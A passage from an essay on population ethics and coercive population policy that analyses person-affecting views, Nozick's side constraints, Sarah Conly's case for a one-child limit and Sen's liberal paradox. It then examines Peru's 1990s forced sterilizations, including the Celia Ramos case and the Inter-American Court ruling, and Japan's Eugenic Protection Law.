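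Giving up Less-Improvable Life Acceptance would make option 3 obligatory once option 2 is available, even though Ella is worse off under option 3 than under option 1. A defender might say that the new people's happiness excuses the harm to Ella in option 3, while nothing excuses the harm to her in option 1. Campbell tests this with another case. Georgia's welfare is 100, and the agent could raise it to 101 only by creating Hank at −1,000. The agent could instead leave Georgia at 100 and create Irving at 1,000. If Irving's happiness excuses leaving Georgia one unit worse off, the agent must create him. But the only difference between creating Irving and creating nobody is that Irving gets a happy life, and according to the asymmetry, that cannot make creating him obligatory.

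Campbell thinks the reply with the fewest drawbacks is to reject Limit Permissible Harm and choose option 2. This seems reasonable in Ella's case, because she would otherwise be miserable and everyone else has a life worth living. But one defence of this choice gives people who exist regardless of the choice absolute priority over people whose existence depends on it, provided the latter have good lives. Suppose Josie could live alone at 100, live at 101 alongside many people at 1, or live at 99 alongside the same people at 99. Absolute priority requires the second option, which gives Josie 2 more units than the third but gives each of the others 98 fewer. A more modest defence could give priority only to people whose lives are below zero. This would favour Ella but not Josie, but preventing one slightly bad life would then matter more than any amount of happiness for people whose lives were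 already good.

A defender could also abandon Harmless Permission. Elizabeth Harman and Seana Shiffrin have argued that pain or injury can harm a person even if she had no better alternative. On their view, option 1 harms Ella even when the only other choice is option 3. Campbell doubts that this helps. If nobody is required to create happy people, it is hard to see how anybody could be required to make Ella worse off to create them, and that is enough for the proof to work again.

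Campbell and Kaczmarek (2024), in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, read an earlier version of the theorem as pointing towards moral requirements to create people with good lives. An official could cite such a requirement as a reason to force births, which would be awkward for anyone who adopted a person-affecting view to protect against coercion.

### When a birth burdens other people

Even if defenders solved all these puzzles, a person-affecting view would still permit a good deal of population control. A child who never exists loses nothing, but her existence can make other people worse off, and the view counts that against having her. Narveson thought people had a duty not to have children who would substantially reduce other people's happiness. If a child would be "a burden upon the public", he wrote, the parents have no right to produce it, and the public has a right to prohibit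 them. He offered this as a suggestion he lacked the space to defend. Supporters of sterilization in Virginia and Sweden used the same argument from public cost.

The argument from income per person also still holds in part. In the village example, a girl's birth lowered average income from 6 to 5.94. If her parents feed her from their own share, their neighbours still have 6 each and have no grounds for complaint. The fall in the average is then only the Fervian king's trick in reverse. But if the villagers share everything equally, each loses about 0.06, and a person-affecting view counts those losses. People partly share some of what China's planners worried about, such as schools.

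Small losses to many people can add up to a case for forced sterilization. Suppose a child would have an excellent life, with a welfare level of 9, but would lower the welfare of each of 100 taxpayers by 0.1. Sterilizing the mother would lower her welfare by 8, which is less than the taxpayers' combined loss of 10.

| Option | Harm to taxpayers | Harm to the mother | Harm to the child | Total harm |
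|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the birth | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Sterilize the mother | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

An official who minimizes harm must sterilize her, because sterilization causes a loss of 8 units and the birth would cause taxpayers a loss of 10. On the total view, the birth is better, because the child's 9 units reduce its net loss to 1. In this case, refusing to count possible people makes coercion easier to justify.

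Climate change provides a current version of the argument. Campbell and Kaczmarek discuss philosophers who think it is often wrong for people in rich countries to have children, because the resulting emissions harm others. If a child's good life gives no reason to create her, her parents' wish for a child seems to be the only thing to weigh against that harm. The philosophers' claim is about what parents should do, but a government that accepted it could cite the same harm to support a legal limit on having children.

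Counting only harm to particular people can also favour compulsory births. Narveson thought that if people would suffer because their population was not growing, one could perhaps require others to have children and punish those who refused. He expected such cases to be exceedingly rare, but a country with too few workers to support its old people could claim to be in that position. He also mentioned the charge that his reasoning would allow people to breed slaves for everyone else's benefit. He believed the charge was false but did not explain why.

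Comparing complaints one person at a time, instead of adding them up, would protect the mother in the table, since she loses 8 units of welfare and no taxpayer loses more than 0.1. But it would protect her only while the burden of another child is spread thinly over many people. If food were so short that another child would leave one neighbour 9 units worse off, the neighbour would have the stronger complaint. In both cases, the state's forced operation on the mother matters to the comparison only because she loses 8 units of welfare.

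## Rights as limits: the argument over a one-child law

An official who minimizes harm treats a forced sterilization as a loss of welfare that other people's gains can outweigh. A side constraint forbids the operation regardless of those gains. The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known defence of this idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), arguing that rights limit what anyone, including a state, may do to a person.

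Suppose a clinic is about to forcibly sterilize five people, and an official can prevent this only by forcibly sterilizing one other person.

| Option | Forced sterilizations in total | Forced sterilizations she carries out |
|---|---|---|
| Operate | 1 | 1 |
| Refuse | 5 | 0 |

If her goal is to minimize rights violations, she goes by the middle column and must operate. If rights are side constraints, she may choose only options with a zero in the last column, so she must refuse. She should still try to stop the clinic by any means that violates nobody's rights.

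Nozick called the goal of minimizing rights violations a "utilitarianism of rights". LibreTexts' summary of his book, *Anarchy, State, and Utopia (Robert Nozick)*, gives his example of someone who punishes a man she knows is innocent in order to calm a mob that would otherwise violate more rights. Nozick objected that this uses one person for the benefit of others and ignores the fact that the victim is separate from them and has only one life. He thought side constraints protect people's capacity to shape their lives by a plan of their own, according to a guide to Nozick by Essential Scholars (2022), and for many people that plan includes children.

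Nozick's argument explains why the escape of the five people at the clinic wouldn't compensate the person the official sterilized. But those five also have only one life each, so the argument doesn't fully explain why that person's refusal matters more than their five operations. One practical reason to respect the refusal is that an official who will violate rights to prevent other violations is easy to blackmail. Anyone who can credibly threaten five people can get the official to operate on a sixth.

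### Conly's argument

The American philosopher Sarah Conly (2016) argues in *One Child*, a book she also summarized in an article, that nobody currently has a right to more than one child. She accepts side constraints. Slavery would be wrong, she writes, even if many people enjoyed its benefits. So she doesn't claim that the public good outweighs a right to a second child. She denies that the right exists, in roughly these steps:

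1. The United Nations expected 11.2 billion people by 2100, and a population that large would cause severe harm through climate change, water shortages, soil depletion and possibly hunger.
2. People can claim a right to something because they need it for a decent life, or because they are entitled to live by their own values.
3. Even if a decent life requires having a child, it doesn't require two.
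4. The freedom to live by one's own values doesn't extend to doing devastating harm to others.
5. So nobody has a right to a second child while the danger lasts.

Conly compares the third step to a right to food, which covers basic nourishment but not lobster and champagne. To support the fourth, she points out that freedom of religion would not protect human sacrifice. Once the population had fallen to a sustainable size, she would aim for an average of two children per couple.

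Even if the state may limit people to one child, it may not enforce the limit by any means it likes. If the only way to keep a trespasser off a distant corner of a field is to shoot him, the owner may not shoot, even though the trespasser has no right to be there. Conly likewise rejects forced sterilization and forced abortion because they violate a right to bodily integrity that people keep even when they have no right to another child.

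Sarah Conly would start with education and better access to contraception, then add tax benefits for one-child families, tax penalties for larger ones, or fines. Magnusson (2016), reviewing *One Child*, reports that she prefers fines in proportion to income, and values them more for expressing that having more children is wrong than for deterring people. She doesn't expect everyone to comply, but she thinks a one-child law could work well enough without brutality, just as states punish theft without cutting off thieves' hands.

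### Mill's marriage laws and the scale of measures

Conly cites John Stuart Mill on the limits of free speech, but Mill also wrote about limits on having children. In *On Liberty* (1859), he defended European laws that forbade couples to marry unless they could show that they had the means to support a family. He thought the state could legitimately pass such laws, though whether they were wise depended on local conditions. He argued that parents wronged a child by creating it without a fair prospect of feeding and educating it, and that in an overcrowded country, large families also harmed other workers by driving down wages.

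The claim about the child faces the non-identity problem, since a poor child may have a life worth living and could not have had richer parents. The claim about wages fits badly with Mill's statement in the same chapter that people who lose out in fair competition have no right to protection from it. A marriage ban is also a poor way to prevent births, because couples can have children without marrying. Unlike Conly's limit, the ban would apply only to the poor.

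Hickey and colleagues place measures on a scale from education to force, where Conly's fines count as penalties. Mill's marriage law is harder to place because it involves no physical interference with people's bodies but forbids an act outright instead of making it more expensive.

Hickey and colleagues want to lower average fertility but do not propose a one-child limit. They cite research suggesting that half a child fewer per woman would supply 16 to 29 percent of the emissions cuts needed by 2050. Their slogan is "carrots for the poor, sticks for the rich". Poor women might receive payments for filling birth-control prescriptions or attending family-planning classes, while richer parents would lose child tax credits or pay a tax, rising with income, on each additional child.

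They also suggest ways to keep incentives from becoming coercive. Governments should publish the goals and results of their programs, and reward the use of contraception instead of penalizing births, because a penalty after a birth can take money from the child.

### Is the right to have children stronger than Conly allows?

The lobster comparison shows only that other people need not supply luxuries. A woman with no claim to free lobster may still eat one she catches herself. Parents who object to a one-child law are usually asking the state to leave them alone, so the comparison doesn't address their objection, and Conly's argument has to rest on harm.

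One problem is that no single birth causes much of the harm. Conly imagines ten people who each give their grandmother a ninth of a lethal dose of poison. None of them makes a difference, since the other nine doses would have killed her, but all ten would be guilty of murder under the law. Sebo (2017), in another review of the book, agrees that a state may sometimes restrict liberty to prevent harm that people cause only together, but thinks Conly needs to defend this claim further. The poisoners differ from parents in an important way, because they share a plan to kill a particular person, whereas parents want a child and contribute slightly to a worldwide problem.

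Fines are also harder to separate from bodily integrity than Conly suggests. Suppose a woman with one child becomes pregnant because her contraception failed. She can avoid the fine only by having an abortion, which Conly says the state may not force on her. Conly criticizes people who have more than one child "when they could do otherwise", which suggests that this woman should be exempt. But to apply that exemption, the state would have to investigate how she became pregnant.

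Other philosophers base reproductive rights on control of one's body rather than on the need for a family. Stanbury (2024), in *Population, Climate Change and the Philosopher's Message*, quotes Christine Overall's view that women's bodily freedom and autonomy are indispensable to their equality and full citizenship. A woman still has an interest in controlling her body after she has had one child. Conly can reply that this control has limits when others suffer, but the dispute then depends again on how much harm one more child does.

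### Who would pay

A fine proportional to income is fairer than a flat fee, but it can still hurt the poor most. Suppose the fine is 10 percent of income. A family with $200,000 a year pays $20,000 and remains comfortable. A family with $20,000 pays only $2,000, but if its rent, food and other necessities cost $19,000, it can no longer afford them. Both children in that family suffer, including the second, who did nothing wrong.

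Stanbury adds that poor women often have less access to contraception and would be more likely to be blamed and scrutinized for exceeding the limit. In a review, Hedberg raises the concern that a worldwide limit would affect African countries most, because birth rates are highest there, and could suggest that Africans need more control than other people. This is a serious objection to a uniform global law, but it applies less to the plan in Conly's article, which offers poor countries help with contraception and directs financial pressure mainly at rich ones.

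Conly's argument doesn't clearly support the same number everywhere. Pachauri (2024), in *Re-examining the role of population policies in climate action*, cites estimates that a birth adds 56 tonnes of emissions in Bangladesh and 9,441 tonnes in the United States. These figures include a share of later descendants' emissions, which critics say counts the same emissions twice. Taken at face value, they imply that one American birth does as much damage as about 169 Bangladeshi births. If harm determines how many children people may have, a one-child limit could be too strict in Bangladesh and too generous in the United States. Magnusson calls Conly's number ad hoc for this reason.

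Magnusson also thinks a state willing to use compulsion should begin by restricting frivolous consumption, and mentions the idea of limiting people to one burger or one flight a year. Conly thinks it is naive to expect people to cut their consumption voluntarily, but Magnusson replies that it is equally naive to expect them to have fewer children voluntarily.

### Falling fertility

The population forecast has fallen since Conly wrote. *Population, consumption and climate colonialism* (Hassan 2024) reports that the United Nations now expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, nearly a billion below the figure Conly used for 2100. In the countries with the highest emissions per person, women already have too few children to replace the population.

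Conly knew that fertility was falling, but she argued that the population will keep growing for decades even if young people each have few children, because there are so many of them. She is right, but this momentum also delays the benefits of any new limit. Pachauri concludes that policies limiting births today are unlikely to reduce emissions soon. That is more pessimistic than the estimate Hickey and colleagues cite, and it suggests that a one-child law would be slow to address an urgent problem.

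The forecast weakens the case for penalties, because much of the decline has come from schooling, contraception and changing preferences. It doesn't refute Conly, though, since 10.3 billion people could still do great damage. Earl, Hickey and Rieder (2017), in *Fertility, Immigration, and the Fight Against Climate Change*, also address the objection that drastic cuts in fertility would wreck the global economy. Their earlier paper suggested that rich countries could make up for having fewer young people by admitting more from poorer ones.

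### The second child's own life

Conly counts the harm that a second child would do to others, and the disappointment of parents and siblings who would have wanted that child. Campbell and Kaczmarek object that arguments like hers leave out the good life the child would have. Anyone who counts only the harm to others assumes without argument that the prospect of a good life is no reason to create a child.

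Conly could make that assumption openly and adopt a person-affecting view. But then she would have difficulty with the non-identity problem, because population policy changes who is born. According to Magnusson, she answers it by saying we can have duties to bring about better states of affairs even when nobody in particular benefits. Once she allows such duties, she has to explain why adding a happy person doesn't make a state of affairs better.

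She has two possible replies. Hedberg reports that she thinks extreme overpopulation would make many lives worse than not being born, in which case extra births could lower total welfare. She could also adopt the average view or a critical level, but those views have problems of their own. Either reply might work, but the case for the one-child limit depends on a disputed answer in population ethics.

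### When a fine or a bribe is too large to refuse

A rule against coercion gives little protection if nobody can say where coercion begins. Hassan, like Hickey and colleagues, judges coercion by whether people are still free to refuse, and this test creates a problem for one-child fines. Hedberg notes that Conly expects the fines to work if they are "high enough", but a fine high enough to stop most people may leave the poor with no acceptable way to have a second child. A lower fine leaves everyone a choice, but the rich can simply pay it and have another child.

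Conly answers that even if such pressure seems coercive, it only prevents people from doing something they have no right to do. That would excuse the pressure if her earlier argument succeeded, but it wouldn't make compliance voluntary. Her answer also makes people's protection against coercion depend entirely on which rights they have, so a state that wanted to use heavier penalties could argue that they have fewer rights.

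Large rewards raise a different worry, which Hickey and colleagues call undue inducement. Suppose a government offers a woman five years' wages to be sterilized. Refusing leaves her no worse off, so the offer isn't a threat, but it may lead her to do something she will regret. Hickey and colleagues reply that existing tax breaks push people towards having children, that smaller families don't generally make people less happy, and that preventing climate change can justify some loss of autonomy. The second reply is more convincing for a payment to delay a birth than for a payment to be permanently sterilized. None of the replies addresses the case of a woman who needs the money to feed the children she already has. Andersson, Brandstedt and Torpman (2021), in *Review article: the ethics of population policies*, quote Betsy Hartmann's remark that for desperately poor people "there is no such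 thing as a free choice". Taken literally, that would rule out every payment to the poor, including wages. A more useful test is whether the state has caused or exploited the woman's need, for instance by making food aid conditional on sterilization.

### How much harm can override a right?

Few people think rights are absolute. Even Nozick left open whether someone may violate a side constraint to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". Arneson (2011), in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism*, criticizes him for sliding from the claim that rights partly limit the pursuit of good results to the claim that they limit it entirely. *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* (2026) argues that Nozick implicitly relied on rights that were less than absolute.

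A common compromise is to set a threshold, so that a right holds unless violating it would prevent a very large amount of harm. How much the right protects people then depends on where the threshold is set. Andersson and colleagues report that Onora O'Neill would allow coercive population policies only against major harm, but her examples of such harm include poverty, pollution and overcrowding as well as war and famine. Most of the time, governments could claim to face at least one of these.

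The result also depends on whether the threshold applies to each operation or to the whole program. Suppose sterilizing 10,000 people by force would prevent a million units of harm, or 100 units per operation, and the threshold is 1,000 units. The program would meet the threshold even though no single operation would. Since each person holds the right separately, the better test is how much harm violating that person's right would prevent. This test would block nearly every mass sterilization program, because a single birth rarely makes much difference. But Conly's case for penalties depends on adding many small harms together, and anyone who accepts that step needs a reason not to add up the benefits of many forced operations too.

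Thresholds also make the protection of rights depend on forecasts, and officials who want to use force have a reason to believe the worst forecast available. According to Andersson and colleagues, Robin Attfield has argued that China's one-child policy was justified if the alternative was catastrophe. But China's fertility had already fallen by half before the policy began, and Ehrlich's forecast of mass starvation in the 1970s had proved wrong.

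### Acts that only risk a violation

An official can also violate rights without intending to. Suppose a public clinic offers voluntary sterilization, and each operation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being forced, perhaps because a relative has threatened the patient. After 1,000 operations, the chance of at least one forced sterilization is about 63 percent. If side constraints forbid any risk of a violation, the clinic must close, and everyone who wants the operation loses access. If they permit small risks, the clinic can stay open even though it will almost certainly sterilize someone against their will eventually.

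Allowing risky acts as long as victims receive compensation doesn't solve the problem. Nozick pointed out that if anyone could break your arm and then pay you for it, people would live in fear. They would also fear a state that sterilized people by accident and then compensated them. A clinic should probably have to take reasonable precautions, such as interviewing patients in private, and stop if abuses continue. But deciding which precautions are reasonable requires weighing costs and benefits, which side constraints were supposed to limit.

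Nozick also thought that people who forbid others to do something merely risky should compensate them for the disadvantage. Having a second child adds slightly to a shared danger and may harm no identifiable person. By his reasoning, a state with a one-child law might have to compensate parents for the restriction instead of fining them.

### Sen's liberal paradox

Rights can also conflict with what everyone wants. Amartya Sen (1970) proved this in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*. He began with choices that seem to be nobody else's business, such as whether you sleep on your back or your belly, and showed that no method of social choice can always produce a best option while meeting three conditions:

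- **Unrestricted domain.** The method works whatever preferences people have.
- **Pareto principle.** If everyone prefers one option to another, it is socially better.
- **Minimal liberalism.** At least two people each have the final say over one pair of options.

In Sen's example, a prude and a lewd man decide which of them, if either, should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The same structure can arise with births. Suppose Ada and Bea each have one child and need fertility treatment to have another, but the clinic has only one place left. Ada thinks the world is overcrowded, but would rather have the child herself than let Bea have it, because she considers Bea a bad mother. Bea wants there to be another child and thinks Ada would be the better parent.

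| Preference | Ada | Bea |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Neither has a child | Ada has a child |
| Second | Ada has a child | Bea has a child |
| Worst | Bea has a child | Neither has a child |

Ada has the final say between having a child herself and neither woman having one. She prefers neither, so "neither" is better than "Ada". Bea has the same say over her own case and prefers to have a child, so "Bea" is better than "neither". Both women prefer "Ada" to "Bea", so by the Pareto principle "Ada" is better than "Bea". The ranking goes in a circle, so whichever option society picks, another is better.

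The two people's choices need not overlap. Suppose one person decides between w and x and prefers w, while the other decides between y and z and prefers y. If both also prefer x to y and z to w, then w is better than x, x than y, y than z, and z than w.

Sen concluded that someone who values even minimal liberty may have to give up the Pareto principle. His conclusion seems right when the preferences are about other people's lives, as Ada's view of Bea's family is. Another response is to assume that people won't have such meddlesome preferences, but this is unrealistic for population policy. List (2004) finds in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* that the paradox also affects republican freedom, roughly freedom from other people's arbitrary power, and that limiting the range of preferences doesn't easily resolve the paradox there either.

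Nozick avoided the circle by denying that rights rank outcomes. In his view, rights let people settle certain matters for themselves, and society ranks only the options that remain. Under this approach, Ada declines the treatment and Bea accepts it, although both would have preferred Ada to have the child. An official who maximized preference satisfaction would have a reason to make Ada pregnant and turn Bea away.

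The women could try to reach that result by contract, with Ada promising to have the child. But she would still prefer not to have it, and if she changed her mind, the promise could be enforced only by forcing a pregnancy on her. Nozick was unusually willing to let people sign away their rights, and even thought a free society would allow adults to sell themselves into slavery. But someone who thinks no contract can oblige a woman to bear a child has to accept the outcome that both women like less.

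## Peru: forced sterilization under a program that required consent

A rule against forced operations protects people only if officials obey it. In the 1990s, Peru's health ministry required counselling and a signed consent form before every sterilization, but it also expected its staff to bring in a certain number of patients. Doctors sterilized about 300,000 women, and thousands of them later complained that they had not freely agreed.

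### The Cairo agreement

In September 1994, delegates from 179 governments met in Cairo for the United Nations conference on population and development. They adopted a program of action that based family planning on individual choice and ruled out coercion. Governments could still aim to slow population growth, but they were not to give health workers targets or quotas for recruiting patients, as India had done. They were to base their goals on people's unmet need for information and services.

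At the UN women's conference in Beijing in September 1995, Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, presented family planning as a way for poor women to take control of their lives, and he defended it against the Catholic Church. The same month, Peru's Congress legalized sterilization as a method of birth control.

The following February, the health ministry approved a national program for 1996 to 2000. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which hears cases against states in the Americas, later examined the program in *Caso Ramos Durand y otros vs. Perú* (Corte Interamericana de Derechos Humanos, 2025). The resolution that created the program gave it two aims, population growth suited to the country's development and the free exercise of the right to reproductive health. Peru told the Court that the program also responded to high numbers of deaths in pregnancy and childbirth.

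According to Verfassungsblog's *Forced Sterilizations on Trial* (2025), the government presented the program as part of a "war on poverty" and pointed out that poor women had more children and less access to contraception. Those facts are a good reason to offer poor women contraception, but not to pressure women who decline it.

### Targets and totals

The program's published goals covered contraception in general. At least 50 percent of women of childbearing age, and 70 percent of those living with a partner, were to use a modern method. Every woman who gave birth or received abortion care in a health facility was to leave with a method, so a woman who declined after hearing the advice counted as a failure to meet the goal.

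The pressure to sterilize is clearest in the ministry's correspondence. In July 1997 the health minister wrote to Fujimori that the "production" of sterilizations was rising as planned. He wanted to keep up the pace until November, because the December holidays would slow it, and he expected the year's total to come close to the target. The ministry had also hired midwives for the areas with the most "cultural resistance".

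Local managers turned such goals into personal quotas. A notice in the Huancavelica region told permanent staff to bring in two patients a month for sterilization and other staff three. It said nobody would be paid for this because it was compulsory. In October 1997 a memo told a health worker in the Piura region to recruit two patients that month or lose their contract. Verfassungsblog reports, however, that some staff received cash or goods for each woman.

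When challenged in 1998, the ministry replied that its goals were estimates of unmet demand and that no worker had a quota or faced a penalty. The reply was close to the wording agreed in Cairo, but the notice and the memo contradict it.

A quota creates pressure even if it starts from an honest estimate. Suppose a health post has five workers who must each recruit two women a month, or 120 a year in total. If 40 local women want to be sterilized, the staff have to recruit the other 80 from women who had not asked for it.

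A congressional investigation counted 314,605 women and 24,563 men sterilized. The women were disproportionately poor, rural and Indigenous. The judgment gives the period for these totals as 1996–2000 in one place and 1990–1999 in another, so the number of operations under the program itself is uncertain. Verfassungsblog cites official records of at least 265,824 sterilizations.

### Why women signed

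The ministry's 1996 manual included a reasonably good consent form. In it, the patient declared that someone had explained the procedure to her and that she understood that it was permanent and carried risks, that temporary methods were available, and that she could change her mind without losing other services. But the manual also told counsellors not to overwhelm patients with information they didn't need.

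Peru's ombudsman examined 90 sterilizations carried out after the manual took effect. Staff had used the correct consent form in 19 of them and filled it in completely in 11.

The ombudsman's office also interviewed 56 women, 35 of whom remembered signing something. Two had signed after the operation, and six had signed under pressure or without knowing what the document was. One said staff would not let her leave the hospital until she signed. About a third of the 56 felt the method had been imposed on them, sometimes because they had no alternative. One woman wanted a contraceptive injection, but the clinic had none. Another wanted her coil taken out, but staff would remove it only after sterilizing her.

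Some women needed the state's help to feed their children. In 1997 community leaders told a newspaper that nurses cut the food aid of mothers who refused sterilization. Requiring written consent does not protect a woman who signs because she would otherwise lose that aid.

The form also relied on a health worker who had a quota to meet. She explained the operation, judged whether the patient had understood, and collected the signature. A manager who checked the file afterwards would see a signed form and another patient counted towards the target, but could not tell whether the patient had understood.

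### Celia Ramos

Celia Ramos was 34 and lived with her husband, three daughters and other relatives in La Legua, a poor village in Piura. In June 1997 she went to the local health post for dental treatment. Nurses and nursing assistants then visited her home repeatedly to persuade her to have her tubes tied. Her daughter Marisela, who was 10 at the time, testified that her mother said no and sometimes pretended to be out.

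On 1 July Ramos signed a form, and two days later she had the operation.

| What the manual required | What happened to Celia Ramos |
|---|---|
| Counselling about the available methods | Nurses kept visiting to promote sterilization |
| A form covering alternatives, risks, permanence and the right to withdraw | She signed a different form, with nothing about the risks or the right to withdraw |
| An assessment before surgery, with high-risk patients sent to a hospital | Staff did not do all the necessary tests and operated in the village health post |

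The form she signed included a statement that pregnancy would seriously endanger her health. Staff had classed her as having "high reproductive risk", but no record shows which tests led to this diagnosis or whether anyone explained it to her.

Staff had turned part of the health post into an operating room and scheduled 15 women for that day. Ramos was the fourteenth. The first operation began at 10:00 and hers at 14:30, which allowed about 21 minutes for each woman before her. She had a severe allergic reaction, and a witness heard her screaming in pain. After the anaesthetist gave her a sedative, she stopped breathing. The post lacked the drugs she needed, and its one small oxygen cylinder was not enough for the journey to intensive care. By the time she reached a clinic in the city of Piura, she was in a coma.

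Staff showed her family a tumour they claimed to have removed, and admitted the next day that this was false. She died on 22 July, twelve days after the health minister wrote his letter about the year's production.

### What happened to the complaints

Nobody in authority opened an investigation or ordered an autopsy. Ramos's husband filed a criminal complaint three days after her death. When the police went to the health post for her medical record, regional health officials had already taken it. Doctors exhumed her body in August but could not establish the cause of death. In December her husband reached a settlement with the regional health authority and withdrew his complaint, and a prosecutor closed the case.

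The ombudsman considered this illegal because Peruvian law did not allow prosecutors to drop serious cases against public officials in this way. His medical adviser concluded that the sterilization had caused her death. The ombudsman filed a complaint against the prosecutor, but a higher prosecutor's office dismissed it in 2000.

Prosecutors later added Ramos's case to a larger investigation of the program, which they closed in 2009 because the time limit for prosecution had passed. They reopened the investigation in 2011 and closed it again in 2014. In 2016, after another reopening, they declined to bring charges over her death because she had signed a form, so they did not investigate the pressure used to obtain her signature.

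In 2018 a senior prosecutor's office ordered charges against Fujimori and others, and a judge opened proceedings in 2021. The Supreme Court annulled the judge's order in 2023. Fujimori died in 2024, and the case is back with prosecutors.

### How many operations were forced?

None of the available figures is a count of all the forced operations.

| What the figure counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Complaints about sterilizations in the ombudsman's second report | 141 |
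| Probable victims identified by prosecutors in 2020 | 1,715 |
| Complaints that prosecutors shelved in 2009 | 2,074 |
| People on the state's register of victims, according to the Ramos family's lawyers | More than 6,000 |
| All women sterilized, according to the congressional investigation | 314,605 |

The true number of forced operations is probably well above the smaller figures, because they leave out anyone who never came forward. Many of the women lived far from a government office, and some spoke little Spanish. But the last figure is certainly too high. Sterilization had only recently become legal as birth control, and some women had presumably been waiting for it. The ombudsman found that a third of the women his office interviewed felt the method had been imposed. We can't apply that share to everyone sterilized, which would give about 100,000 forced operations, because his office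 was investigating complaints and the women it interviewed were therefore not typical.

Whether the program was genocide is also disputed. In *The Celia Ramos Ruling and the Long Fight for Justice in Peru*, Carranza Ko (2026) argues that it was genocide against Indigenous women. A congressional subcommittee reported signs of genocide in 2002, but Congress shelved the accusation the next year. As in Greenland, the difficulty is proving intent. Officials clearly wanted fewer births among the poor, many of whom were Indigenous, but that does not prove they intended to destroy Indigenous people as a group.

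### The judgment

The Inter-American Court decided the case on 25 November 2025 and published its judgment on 5 March 2026. Peru had argued that Ramos chose the operation and that the signed form proved it. The Court found that she was the victim of a state policy, directed from the highest levels of government, that promoted mass sterilization through threats and coercion. It noted that health workers called recruiting women *captar*, which can also mean "capture". It held Peru responsible for violating her rights to life, liberty, health, information, equality and private life, among others.

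The Court's standard for valid consent has four parts, which it treats as connected:

- **Prior.** The patient agrees before the procedure. There is an exception for emergencies, but a planned sterilization is never an emergency.
- **Free.** Nobody uses threats, pressure, misinformation or improper incentives, and nobody asks a woman to decide during childbirth or immediately after it.
- **Full and informed.** Staff explain the risks, the alternatives and the permanence of the operation without waiting for questions. They do so in terms the patient understands, tell her that the decision is hers alone, and give her time to think.

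Sterilization counts as forced if staff obtain consent through physical or psychological pressure, even if the patient signs a form. Ramos consented before the operation, as required, but her consent failed the other tests. Her form stated that she had heard about other methods, so Global Justice Center's *Ramos Durand et al. v. Peru* (2026) is not quite right in listing alternatives among the things missing from it. But the Court found no record that anyone had explained those methods.

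The Court defines force broadly, and its definition does not make clear how hard a doctor may try to persuade a patient who is making a dangerous choice. That question didn't arise in Ramos's case, because the people visiting her worked under quotas and nobody had documented a medical need.

The Court classified what happened to Ramos as a grave human rights violation. Santana Sánchez explains in *What Happens When Transitional Justice Leaves Victims of Reproductive Violence Behind?* that Peru therefore may not use time limits or amnesties to block an investigation. She adds that no court had previously used the term "reproductive violence". The Court did not find that Peru had tortured Ramos, because it lacked evidence about intent, and it declined to rule on whether the program was a crime against humanity.

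Peru must pay Ramos's family about $340,000, according to the Associated Press (2026). It must also continue the criminal investigation, apologize at a public ceremony, offer her daughters scholarships and adopt a single national rule on informed consent. Other orders could help people outside the family. According to the Global Justice Center, these include a way to report violations of consent, a register of deaths linked to the program and a reparations policy for survivors. Peru had already created a register of victims in 2015, and in 2023 a court in Lima ordered reparations for the people on it.

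It is unclear how far Peru has complied. It had six months to publish the judgment and has a year to hold the ceremony. The justice ministry did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked for comment in March. In May, Carranza Ko still wondered whether the president due to take office in July would support the survivors' demands.

### Japan's Eugenic Protection Law

Peruvian health workers broke a rule that required consent, whereas Japanese law allowed forced sterilization. The Eugenic Protection Law, in force from 1948 to 1996, aimed to "prevent the birth of inferior descendants" and to protect mothers' health. It permitted some sterilizations with the patient's consent and others with a prefectural board's approval, whether or not the patient agreed. About 25,000 people were sterilized under these provisions, according to the Supreme Court of Japan's *Case seeking state redress*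 (2024).

In 1953 Japan's health ministry told prefectural governors that doctors could use physical restraint, anaesthetics or deception when this was truly unavoidable. Japan had targets too, and in 1954 and 1957 the ministry complained that prefectures were performing fewer operations than planned and asked them to do more.

Even the consent procedure failed. In 1960 a deaf woman became pregnant, and her mother took her to a hospital, where doctors performed an abortion and sterilized her. The doctors treated the mother's agreement as consent from the woman and her partner.

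Japan removed these provisions in 1996, but for years afterwards it maintained that the operations had been legal and required no compensation. Five people sued the state in September 2018 and February 2019. That April parliament approved paying each survivor 3.2 million yen, but the government argued in court that the five had sued too late, because such claims expired after 20 years under the civil code.

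On 3 July 2024 the Supreme Court of Japan held that the provisions had violated the constitution. It also refused to let the government rely on the time limit. The state had promoted the operations for 48 years and then insisted they were lawful, so it could not fairly blame the victims for not suing sooner. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida apologized the same day and promised to consider wider compensation, according to the Cabinet Public Affairs Office's *Press Conference by Prime Minister Kishida Regarding the Ruling on a Lawsuit* (2024). That October parliament raised the payment to 15 million yen, about twice what Denmark will pay each Greenlandic victim.

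The Supreme Court ruled 64 years after the deaf woman's operation, too late to prevent any of the operations. By then, she and another of the five people who had brought the case were dead. The Inter-American Court ruled 28 years after Ramos's operation.

### Safeguards that work before the operation

A ban on targets would have removed the motive for much of the pressure in Peru. It would have to cover staff appraisals, contracts and prizes as well as national plans, because a ministry can always describe its target as an estimate of demand. In January 1998 the ombudsman proposed a better goal, based on the share of patients who receive information about every method. Staff can meet that goal whatever a patient decides, so although they might still rush the explanation, they would gain nothing by pressuring her to agree.

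The ministry accepted most of his proposals, including a 72-hour wait between information and surgery, but put off changing its coverage goals. Doctors could skip the wait if a woman had "high reproductive risk", the label staff had given Ramos. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights reported in 2000 that mass sterilizations, many of them forced, had continued after the promised reforms.

Monitoring could have caught the problem early, because there were obvious warning signs, such as missing forms, fifteen operations in one day at a village health post, and hardly any vasectomies. Interviewing a random sample of patients in their own languages would have revealed more and given a better estimate of how many had been forced. But monitors need the power to stop operations. In July 1996, a year before Ramos died, press reports of incentives for sterilization led the health ministry to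 promise to investigate itself. The ombudsman was independent but could only make recommendations. The Center for Reproductive Rights' *Inter-American Court Finds Peru Guilty of Forced Sterilization, Reproductive Violence* (2026) notes that oversight bodies identified violations that the state did not address.

In Japan, the law allowed many of the forced operations, so monitors who checked only whether officials were following it would have approved them until parliament banned them. A ban on targets might still have reduced the number of operations, since the ministry was pressing prefectures to perform more than they were arranging on their own.

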